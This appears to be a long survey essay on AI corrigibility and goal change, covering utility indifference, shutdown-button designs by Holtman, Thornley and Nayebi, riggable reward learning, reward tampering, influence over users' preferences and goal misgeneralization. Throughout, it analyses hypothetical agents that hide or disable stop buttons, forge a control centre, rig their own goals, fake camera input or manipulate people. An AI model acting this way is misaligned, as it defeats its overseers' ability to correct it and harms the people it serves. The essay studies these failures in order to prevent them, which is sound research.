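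An agent like this has no reason to maintain the means of correcting it. Suppose the robot receives new goals by radio, and its receiver breaks. Repairing the receiver would reduce the robot's utility by 1 unit. The robot expects 60 units whether or not the receiver works, so it will not make the repair, although it would not have given up any utility to break the receiver either.

The same problem affects any agents that the robot builds. Say it needs a helper to carry boxes. A helper that ignores changes of goal is slightly quicker to program, and would do great harm by the standard of the new goal:

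| Helper | Value without the change | Value with the change, before correction | Correction | What the robot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts changes | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Ignores changes | 61 | −500 | 561 | 61 |

The robot builds the helper that ignores changes because the correction makes up for all the harm. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so however small the advantage and however great the harm. They report that Armstrong's version of the method avoids this failure, but that the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and accepts bad gambles. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that an AI that rewrites itself would not automatically stay indifferent.

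The correction also distorts how the agent values bets. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Building the arm therefore has an expected utility of 10, although it doesn't affect the coin.

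The hospital robot could use this to justify reckless plans. Suppose it can choose either a safe job worth 60 or a plan that has one chance in a thousand of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. If it can ensure that the technician steps in whenever the plan fails, perhaps by starting to break things, the plan counts as 100. If the technician tends to change the robot's goals when it is doing especially well, the robot also has a motive to alter that habit.

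Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might correct the bets, but do not work out the details. The correction would depend on what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, much as an act's value in causal decision theory depends on what would happen if the agent performed it. If the coin landed tails, it would still have landed tails without the press, so the agent would receive nothing. The arm would then be worth 5, minus the effort of building it. This correction would not fix the helper case, because the robot would still receive full compensation for the harm.

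The last two conditions also conflict, since building an obedient helper takes effort that could have gone into the normal goal. The designer has to decide how much of that goal the agent should give up. "As much as necessary" is a dangerous answer, because an agent could use up all its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. The designer also has to define "shut down", because an AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its heavy machinery at once.

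### Holtman's safety layer

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) puts a safety layer around an agent that maximizes utility and can reason about preserving its own utility function. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile" universes, roughly those containing nothing strong enough to break it. The layer also gives the agent an incentive to protect key parts of it, an incentive that the design of Soares and colleagues does not provide.

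In one of Holtman's examples, an agent that makes cars can also press or disable its stop button. Doing either would create no extra utility and would use resources that could have gone into making cars, so the agent leaves the button alone. If pressing or disabling it took no resources, the agent would have no preference either way. Designers therefore have to build the agent and the button so that any interference takes substantial resources.

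Holtman considers this fairly easy to arrange but describes ways it could go wrong. If the stop command comes from a control centre that signs its messages with a private key, the agent could disable the button by obtaining the key and building a fake centre. An attacker could also create a situation in which the agent's normal goal rewards tampering. Holtman thinks silently disabling the button is usually more dangerous than pressing it. Staff would notice at once if the agent stopped, but they might not discover that the button was disabled until they needed it.

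### Thornley's comparisons between equal lengths

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to remove the preference that leads an agent to resist shutdown. Thornley's 2024 theorem, which Thorstad sets out in detail, concerns an agent that can make the press of a shutdown button more likely, make it less likely, or leave the button alone. The agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

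The proof makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences do not depend on which other options are available, and they are transitive. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and it is indifferent to moving probability between equally good results. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. Finally, it does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards.

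Thorstad suggests that some natural replies reject the last assumption, and introduces the issue with the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. This example shows that an agent can obey a command against its ordinary preferences. But Thornley's theorem is about what the agent does before the command, and a dog that always drops things when told to may still learn to avoid hearing the command.

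The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between a future in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does. Thornley's proposal from 2025, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes it, is an agent that compares only histories of the same length. Suppose someone may switch the hospital robot off at noon. The chance is 0.5 if the robot leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it spends 5 units hiding it:

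| | Off at noon | Works until evening | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Hide the button | 25 | 55 | 52 |

An ordinary robot hides the button because this makes the longer day more likely. Thornley's robot compares its options separately for each length of day. It leaves the button alone because that gives 30 rather than 25 on the shorter day and 60 rather than 55 on the longer one.

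Simple indifference between the two lengths would not be enough. A robot that was indifferent between 30 by noon and 60 by evening would prefer 61 by evening to 30 by noon, so a slightly better afternoon would give it a reason to hide the button. Thornley's robot has no preference in either case, which means that its preferences are incomplete. (Whether a rational agent can have such gaps is a more general dispute.)

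*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the design can lower performance and does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. For example, a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of still working after noon might spend the morning charging its battery for the afternoon. The paper offers a different method that can be applied to any goal. It claims that this method meets every condition of Soares and colleagues except the one about building other agents, which an extension addresses.

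Thornley's design also gives less protection for a change of goals than for a shutdown. If the technician makes the robot quiet and it then works until evening, its day is as long as it would have been without the change, so the robot can compare the two histories. Judged by its present goal, it prefers the one without the change by 55. The technician would therefore have to switch the robot off before changing anything.

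### Nayebi's ranking of utilities

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* starts from a proof that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off for a reward of 0, it can rewire its rewards to a very high constant, and some states that people consider catastrophic bring positive reward. Nayebi instead combines five separate utilities, or "heads", in order of priority:

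U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The heads reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights α have to be far enough apart that the task can never outweigh safety. (The sum is still a single number, so the design escapes the impossibility result because of what its heads measure, not because there are five of them.)

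Suppose the task has a weight of 1 and can be worth anything from −100 to 100, caution has a weight of 500 and truthfulness has a weight of 600. Nayebi's condition then requires the weight for waiting to be more than 600 + 250 + 100 = 950. Suppose it is 1,000. The agent scores +1 on this head for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off, a difference of 2,000 after weighting. The combined weighted scores for truthfulness, caution and the task can differ by at most 1,200 + 500 + 200 = 1,900 between options, so the agent will wait, provided that waiting does not itself affect the switch.

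To ensure caution, Nayebi also requires the weighted penalty for an irreversible step to exceed any possible difference in the task score. Otherwise, a step with a penalty of only 0.1 would lose 50 on caution, and the agent would take it for a gain of 60 on the task. With these weights, every irreversible step must carry a penalty of more than 0.4.

Nayebi proves that, in a single decision, an agent with suitable weights always waits for approval, leaves its off switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. This does not guarantee that the agent is useful, since an obedient agent can still do harm. Nayebi shows that the expected result for people is not negative if two more conditions hold. The human must switch the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and shutdown must not have a negative expected value.

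If the agent learns the heads from data, the guarantee becomes a limit on the probability of failure:

P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

C is the sum of 1/Δ for three safety margins, one of which is 2,000 − 1,900 = 100 in the example. An error of 0.01 in the head for waiting becomes an error of 10 after weighting. That margin alone raises the limit to 4 × 10 / 100, or 40 per cent, so the heads must be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful.

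Nayebi's theorem for many steps applies only to agents that heavily discount future rewards. It requires every margin to be larger than 2B × γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted value of the task. The margin for caution cannot be more than α₄, the smallest of the four safety weights, which is less than a quarter of B. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means a reward three steps away would count for less than one seven-hundredth of its value. Many reinforcement learning agents use a discount factor of 0.9 or higher.

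To protect later agents, the designer hard-wires the five heads and makes every new agent inherit them unchanged. Someone could still hack an agent and overwrite the heads. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible hacked agent, whether it will ever break the conditions, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. Nayebi's agent loses performance because it always waits for approval, even in cases like Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, where an AI does better by sometimes acting without asking.

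## When a change of goals counts as learning

The hospital robot learns nothing about the ward when a technician replaces its goal, but it probably learns something when a nurse tells it that the patients need quiet. This difference matters most for an agent that learns its goals while it works, because such an agent partly controls what it experiences and may look for experiences that leave it with easy goals.

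Suppose the robot adopts whatever goal the nurse on duty gives it, and measures its success by the goal it ends up with. It would score 60 for fast deliveries and 20 for quiet ones. The day nurse always asks for speed and the night nurse for quiet, so the robot does best by reporting to the day nurse, whatever the patients need. A robot that measured everything by its present goal would have the opposite fault of trying to keep that goal.

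### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. Their framework has four parts:

- A history is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations.
- An environment gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a probability for each.
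- A reward function gives every complete history a number.
- A goal-learning process gives the probability of each reward function after every complete history.

The value of a policy π is then:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h)

The outer sum is over complete histories h, and the inner sum is over reward functions R. A policy can raise V by producing histories that score well on a given reward function, which is what the designer wants, or by producing histories after which an easier reward function applies.

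This definition of a goal-learning process is so broad that it even covers an agent that pursues whatever goal is written on a piece of paper and can write on that paper. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that separate real learning from cases like this.

A process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over environments μ. P(R | μ) links each environment to a reward function, and the agent's actions cannot change that link. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. An agent that treats its final goal as an estimate of something outside itself should learn this way.

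The other condition concerns averages. The expected reward function after a history h is:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R

A process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the average of e over the complete histories that may follow is the same for every policy. This implies that for every action a:

e(h) = Σ P(o | h, a) × e(hao)

Here o is the next observation, and hao is the history extended by a and o. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The agent may expect its goal to change after the next observation, but it can't expect the change to go in a particular direction, whichever action it chooses.

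Ordinary learning from evidence has this property. The robot in the earlier example is 60 per cent confident that the ward needs speed, and it can ask the nurse. Hearing "speed", which has a probability of 0.58, would raise its confidence to 93 per cent, and hearing "quiet" would lower it to 14 per cent. The average weighted by probability is 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.143 = 0.60, so the robot cannot expect asking to move its confidence toward either goal. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable for the same reason.

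### The child who asks a parent

In the main example that Armstrong and colleagues use, a child is choosing between two careers and adopts whichever one a parent recommends. The child can ask only one parent. Being a banker is the easier goal and brings a reward of 10, while being a doctor brings a reward of 1. Whether the child is learning depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Process |
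|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child can find out which career they favour by asking either of them. But if the child knows that they disagree, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

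When the parents' answers are independent, the child can't push the result towards banking by choosing which parent to ask, because each has an even chance of recommending it. But no fact about the parents fixes the right career in every case. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain of banking after asking the mother, or of medicine after asking the father. A fact that fixed the right career in this environment would have to make it both banking and medicine, which is impossible, so the process is influenceable.

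*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the balance between the parents holds only if the two ways of disagreeing are equally likely, and that reading one parent's diary could upset it. Suppose the mother's diary raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 0.8. Asking her is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. If the parents had agreed on a career beforehand, the diary would be evidence about both answers, and the child would still have no reason to favour one parent.

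### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can also go badly wrong when no diary is involved. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets the opposite reward. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it will be rewarded when the side it plays loses.

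Swapping which coin result leads to which goal leaves the probability of each reward function at one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should make the swap, because losing to an opponent who is trying to win is much easier than winning. Unriggability only keeps the average goal fixed, so it doesn't prevent the swap.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless prove that the two conditions are almost equivalent. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that matches its probability for every observation and its expected reward function for every history, provided the set of environments is large enough. The two processes therefore have the same best policies. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this with a ghost that has already chosen the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child would see the same answers with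 the same probabilities as when asking independent parents, but would now be learning a fact about what the ghost wants.

The chess agent's goal can also be made uninfluenceable by adding a hidden fact to the agent's model. Suppose this fact settles in advance whether the agent will be rewarded for a win by white or by black, and the coin then lands whichever way fits that fact and the agent's choice about swapping. The swap now affects only which side the agent plays, so its goal is uninfluenceable, but it still arranges to lose. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance by itself. Whether a process really uncovers facts depends on whether the environments in the agent's model are believable, and this one isn't, because the way a real coin lands doesn't depend on the agent's reward or its choice about swapping.

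The facts that determine the correct reward function can also be odd. For the case without the ghost, where the parents answer independently, Armstrong and colleagues match the child's learning process to one in which the correct reward function is 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor if both parents would say "banker", and an even mixture of banker and doctor if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", averaging these two functions gives pure banker, as required. But the first function penalizes becoming a doctor, although neither parent ever recommended avoiding medicine.

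### Worse by every standard

A riggable process can make an agent choose something that is worse by every goal it might adopt. Return to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother now costs 1 whichever career is right:

| | Judged as a banker | Judged as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

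Asking the father is better by both standards, but the child asks the mother, because a child who asks her becomes a banker and gets 9, while one who asks the father becomes a doctor and gets 1. The child would ask the mother as long as the penalty for doing so was below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice if it follows its best policy. They also prove that any riggable process can be made to produce one by replacing its reward functions with others in a consistent way, without changing the learning rule. The best policy is then certain to do worse than some other policy by every one of the new reward functions.

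A small change can make a process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gives users access if they type the right password. The process remains unriggable if the bot can ask users for the password, but if it can also send them other messages, its best policy is to tell every user the password and then let them all in.

### What the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that can turn any goal-learning process into an uninfluenceable one. They compare three instructions to a new agent, each about a reward function in an envelope:

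- Maximize the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago.
- Maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour's time.
- Maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched you on.

An agent can't change an instruction given an hour ago, but it can write one that is still to come. If its goal is instead whatever instruction would have appeared without its involvement, writing a new message achieves nothing, because that message is no evidence of what someone else would have written.

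To apply this generally, the designer picks a default policy, d, and asks what the original learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | d, μ) × P(R | h)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does. If the default is to ask the mother, the child's correct career is whatever the mother would say, and asking the father is useful only as evidence of what she would say.

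Another repair, which is purely algebraic, adds a compensating reward function after each action to restore the average. It resembles the correction in utility indifference, and it produces strange goals. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. If the child asks the father instead, hearing "doctor" produces an even mixture of the two goals, and hearing "banker" produces 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor. The average is pure banking, as it would be after asking the mother, so the process is unriggable, but the child never adopts the goal the father names.

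### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual remedy on a small grid. The agent started one square from the father and two squares from the mother, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and the agent lost 0.1 each turn. If it reached either object without asking a parent, it counted each career as half right. A standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, while a counterfactual agent aimed at what the mother would have said. Both agents learned by trial and error, in 1,000 runs for each set of beliefs.

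| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the standard agent still walked over to ask her, because only her answer could make it a banker. The detour reduced its reward by 0.4 by either career's standard. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. It could count half of the banker's reward of 10 as long as it hadn't asked, even though it had enough information to know that asking would make it a doctor.

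When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. Its low score of 2.45 depends on the designers' choice to treat the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's answer, asking him would have been right. This result therefore shows less than the pointless detour and the refusal to ask, which don't depend on that choice.

### Tampering with the reward

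An agent can also change its goal without asking anyone, by interfering with the program that calculates its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies this with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a motive to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions through that thing to its reward. The designer can therefore rule the motive out if there is no such chain, but the presence of a chain doesn't prove that the agent has the motive.

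In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward program mistakenly pays for rocks and penalizes diamonds. The program is corrected if the agent passes the user's square, and the agent can also flip the settings itself by stepping on them. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best policy would be for five designs:

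| What the agent maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Makes the program pay for both, then collects both |
| Reward by its present program, allowing for how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward by its present program, planning as if its later actions would not change | Lets the user correct it, then collects diamonds |
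| The reward the user intends, which it has to infer | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| The reward the program would have paid under a safe default policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that plans as if its later actions would not change has no motive to prevent or cause a correction, much like an agent with utility indifference. It also does not prepare for one. An agent that infers what the user intends can prepare for several possible goals, and may therefore be more careful about side effects.

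Both kinds of uninfluenceable learning have weaknesses. An agent that infers the user's intentions needs a rule for what each piece of feedback implies about them. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from data. The counterfactual agent can learn how people normally produce updates, if they would produce them the same way under the default policy. But it may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under that policy. Suppose the hospital robot starts knocking over drip stands at night, and a nurse tells it to stay out of the ward. If the default policy is to remain at the charging station, the nurse would never have given that order, so the robot has no reason to obey it.

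Both kinds of agent also have a motive to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might interrogate people forcefully to get it. They suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process, so that it would have no motive to stop the user from switching off learning and locking in its current goal.

An agent that leaves the program alone can still feed it false input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, so the program gives reward for diamonds that aren't there. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image, since an agent that put the pictures there has enough information to infer that they are fake. This works only if the program interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's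 model of the world represents what the task is about.

### A fixed goal can still reward manipulation

An uninfluenceable learning process prevents the agent from choosing its goal, but the goal may still be a bad one. Suppose a robot's learning process always settles on the same reward function, the amount that its teacher smiles, whatever the robot does. This process is uninfluenceable, but the robot still has a strong reason to drug the teacher if that would produce more smiles.

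This can fairly be called a badly chosen goal, and Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave the problem of choosing a good one unsolved. But that means the condition achieves less, because the agent can still try to change people's minds even when those minds have no effect on which goal it learns.

A good standard that no action can affect is also hard to write down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that "ask a parent" requires definitions of both "ask" and "parent". If the hospital robot's standard is the nurse's considered opinion, the designer has to decide whether an answer counts when the nurse is exhausted or afraid of a manager who is listening. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* calls the rule that connects behaviour to preferences "massively underdefined", because it has to cover people's biases and even whether someone still counts as the same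 person after brain surgery.

The attempt also conflicts with the wish to change final goals directly. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, when they know least about their mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is "almost unriggable" but easier to change.

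### When people's own values change

People also choose experiences that change their goals. Someone who takes a summer job in a hospital may come to care about medicine, and may have known this was likely. By the definition above, this process is riggable, but few people would call it cheating.

One could defend the definition by saying that the job revealed a fact, such as how satisfying this person would find medical work. *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought* observes that talk of learning one's values implies that such a fact exists, but that whether it does is a separate question. If the job created the interest instead of revealing it, the change was not learning in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. It may still have been good, so the definition can't be the test of which changes people should accept.

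This matters for any AI that serves people, because their preferences may change while it serves them, and the AI may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it changes his preferences, and he then rates each further one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, will show him the first one if it plans at least three steps ahead.

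A close relative of the counterfactual remedy is to judge the AI by the preferences people would have had without it. That would protect Bob. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet and who would hate the life once he had it. Without the AI, Derek would never become a poet and would keep the ambition. An AI that serves this ambition will therefore push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every day of it at −10. Under this standard, an AI also gets no credit for helping people reach better values than they would have reached alone, as teachers and therapists often try to do.

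Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most careful one permits only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. They also point out that the influence could look welcome in a different story with the same probabilities and rewards. If the videos taught Bob to enjoy exercise, for instance, many people would be glad that the AI had persisted. The probabilities and rewards alone therefore don't determine which changes are legitimate.

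Later work has mostly tried to explain in more detail how preferences change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow only legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which requires knowing what caused each change. The learning method should give later answers more weight if people have thought harder about the question, and treat mere fluctuations as noise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines whole populations and warns that a system tied strongly to a population's past preferences will fit that population less and less as society changes.

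Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI. They propose limiting how AI systems influence that process, so that people's values stay coherent and are ones they would endorse on reflection. Some of the evidence they review poses a problem for any agent that learns by asking, because the wording of a question can affect the answer. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Similarly, a nurse may favour speed if a robot asks whether patients should get their medicine sooner, but quiet if it asks whether it should wake them. If the nurse had no settled view before the question, the robot's wording helps determine its goal, and there is no earlier answer for a counterfactual standard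 to recover.

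## Whether subgoals outlive the goals they served

Suppose the hospital permanently removes the lock from the medicine cupboard. The key no longer raises the robot's chance of delivering anything, so its differential desirability is −10, the utility lost by fetching it. A robot that recalculates this value before every trip will leave the key on its hook. But a robot that has fetched the key a thousand times may have stored a high value for it, or a habit of turning left towards the hook. It will then keep fetching the key until something corrects what it has stored. In theory, a subgoal loses its desirability when it stops serving its parent goal, but in practice this depends on what the agent stores and how it updates it.

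### Subgoal stomp and habituation

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* uses the term "subgoal stomp" for an error in which an AI pursues a subgoal at the expense of its final goal. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved in 2001. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone, probably including the person who asked. Yudkowsky compares this to putting your shoes on before your socks.

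An AI that derives its subgoals from its final goal could make this mistake if it lacked the knowledge or computing power to foresee the consequences. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely in a powerful AI, because an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm. Programmers would also see many smaller mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory first.

Programmers could also cause the error by giving the AI, as a final goal, something they want only as a means. The AI would then lack information it needs to decide when to stop, such as the fact that a proof is useful only if there is someone to read it, or that nobody wants one badly enough to kill six billion people. Yudkowsky noticed that people who worried about controlling AI often proposed this because they thought an unconditional goal would have no loopholes.

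Habituation is a slower process. An AI that often pursues a subgoal may build up shortcuts for it, then apply them where they no longer make sense. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening between 6.22 and 6.53. After eight weeks, the programmer asks at 7.13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen", because it has formed the habit of starting with "six". Yudkowsky deliberately chose a mistake no human would make, whereas people who worry about habituation usually imagine an AI growing attached to survival or power, which humans evolved to want anyway.

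An AI with a causal goal system would treat such habits as errors and try to prevent them, and Yudkowsky expected it to get better at this as it became more intelligent. The main remedy is to record where each shortcut came from. The hospital robot's rule "fetch the key first" would carry a note that it serves delivery and assumes a locked cupboard. If the lock is removed, the robot can cancel every rule that assumes a locked cupboard without re-examining the rest. Wang's NARS keeps no permanent record of this kind because of the resources it would take. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI predict where it will need flexibility and avoid forming habits there.

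Yudkowsky makes an exception for decisions that change the goal system itself. If an AI got into the habit of approving such changes, the habit could alter the final goal that is supposed to correct bad habits. He accepts that this could be catastrophic and recommends that the AI examine every such decision deliberately and look far ahead.

A footnote describes what might happen when an AI permanently achieves its final goal. Every action then has zero desirability, so the AI might stop or act at random. But if change propagation was incomplete, some subgoals might still be marked as valid, and the AI might keep pursuing them.

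Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AI storing its final goal separately from its habits and being able to check those habits against the goal. This is clearest in the reply to people who feared that an AI might come to prefer curiosity to Friendliness because curiosity had been so rewarding. Yudkowsky answered that positive feedback should not be able to change final goals, or to wipe out whole systems of thought as it could in a neural network. Most of the later evidence comes from neural networks trained by feedback, the kind of system Yudkowsky set aside in this reply.

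### Changing the reward or the route

Psychologists test for outdated values with revaluation experiments, in which they change part of a task after training and see whether people change their choices accordingly. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes one design. Participants learn two sequences of three images or other stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with one of two changes. In reward revaluation, the experimenters swap the rewards. In transition revaluation, they swap the third stimuli, so each second stimulus now leads to the other sequence's third stimulus and reward. Participants then choose between the two starting stimuli, which they have not seen since the change.

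For the robot, the starting points could be two corridors. The left one leads through a storeroom to a desk where a delivery earns 10, and the right one leads through another storeroom to a desk where it earns 1. After training, someone carries the robot to the storerooms and lets it discover a change from there. Three kinds of learner would then choose differently:

| Learner | What it stores | After the rewards swap | After the routes swap |
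|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | One value for each corridor | Still goes left | Still goes left |
| Successor representation | The places each corridor leads to, and the reward at each place | Goes right | Still goes left |
| Model-based | A map of single steps, and the reward at each place | Goes right | Goes right |

The model-free robot has stored values of 10 and 1 for the corridors, and will keep them until it walks down the corridors again. The model-based robot recalculates both values from its map. The successor representation is a compromise between these designs, with values calculated as:

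V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × r(s′)

Here r(s′) is the reward at place s′, and M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent expects after starting from s, with later visits discounted. As *Reward Bases* points out, an agent that has stored M can recalculate every value as soon as a reward changes. For the earlier robot, four moves from the ward, the cut in the reward would affect the starting position's value in one calculation instead of after four rounds.

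*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that an agent can learn M with a model-free learner's simple updates, so it can make flexible choices without planning. But M describes where the agent goes under its old policy. If someone puts a reward in a room the robot never enters, M stores zero visits to that room, so the robot gives the reward no value.

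A robot of this kind would therefore update its subgoals after some changes but not others. It would stop fetching the key as soon as delivery lost its reward. If someone removed the lock instead, it would keep fetching the key, because its stored predictions would still show a low chance of delivering without it.

People show a similar pattern. In two experiments published in 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that participants adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. This fits the successor representation, but a model-based learner could produce the same pattern if it learned about routes more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, which corrects 90 per cent of an error about rewards each time but only 30 per cent of an error about routes. With those rates, after one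 look at the swapped rewards, the robot would value the left corridor at 1.9 and the right one at 9.1, before discounting, and would switch. After one look at the swapped routes, it would value them at 7.3 and 3.7 and still go left. A second look would bring the values to 5.4 and 5.6, just enough to make it switch.

Under either explanation, a participant who makes the old choice after the route changes has an outdated prediction. We don't need to assume that the participant has come to want the middle stimulus for its own sake.

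### The coin and the keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that a trained agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned a reward of 10 for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

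Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins wherever they were.

CoinRun is not quite a case of a subgoal outliving its goal, because nothing suggests that the agent ever ran right in order to get the coin. Running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training, and the agent learned the easier one. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a closer example. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect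 every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures that showed the keys it was carrying.

The CoinRun agent also shows that a stored value and a habit can differ within one system. Its "critic" estimated the value of each situation, and its "actor" chose the moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the final wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going through the wall all 114 times. Correcting the stored value might therefore not have corrected the behaviour.

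To distinguish a misplaced goal from a blind routine, Langosco and colleagues compared whether an agent's path through a small grid was better explained by an attempt to maximize some reward or by a fixed policy with no goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it headed efficiently for the place where its goal used to be, and a 0.07 probability when it had memorized a route and got stuck after starting from a new position. A similar test would suit the hospital robot. If it still has the goal of holding the key, it should find a new way to the hook when someone blocks the usual corridor, while a robot with only a habit would drive into the obstruction. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

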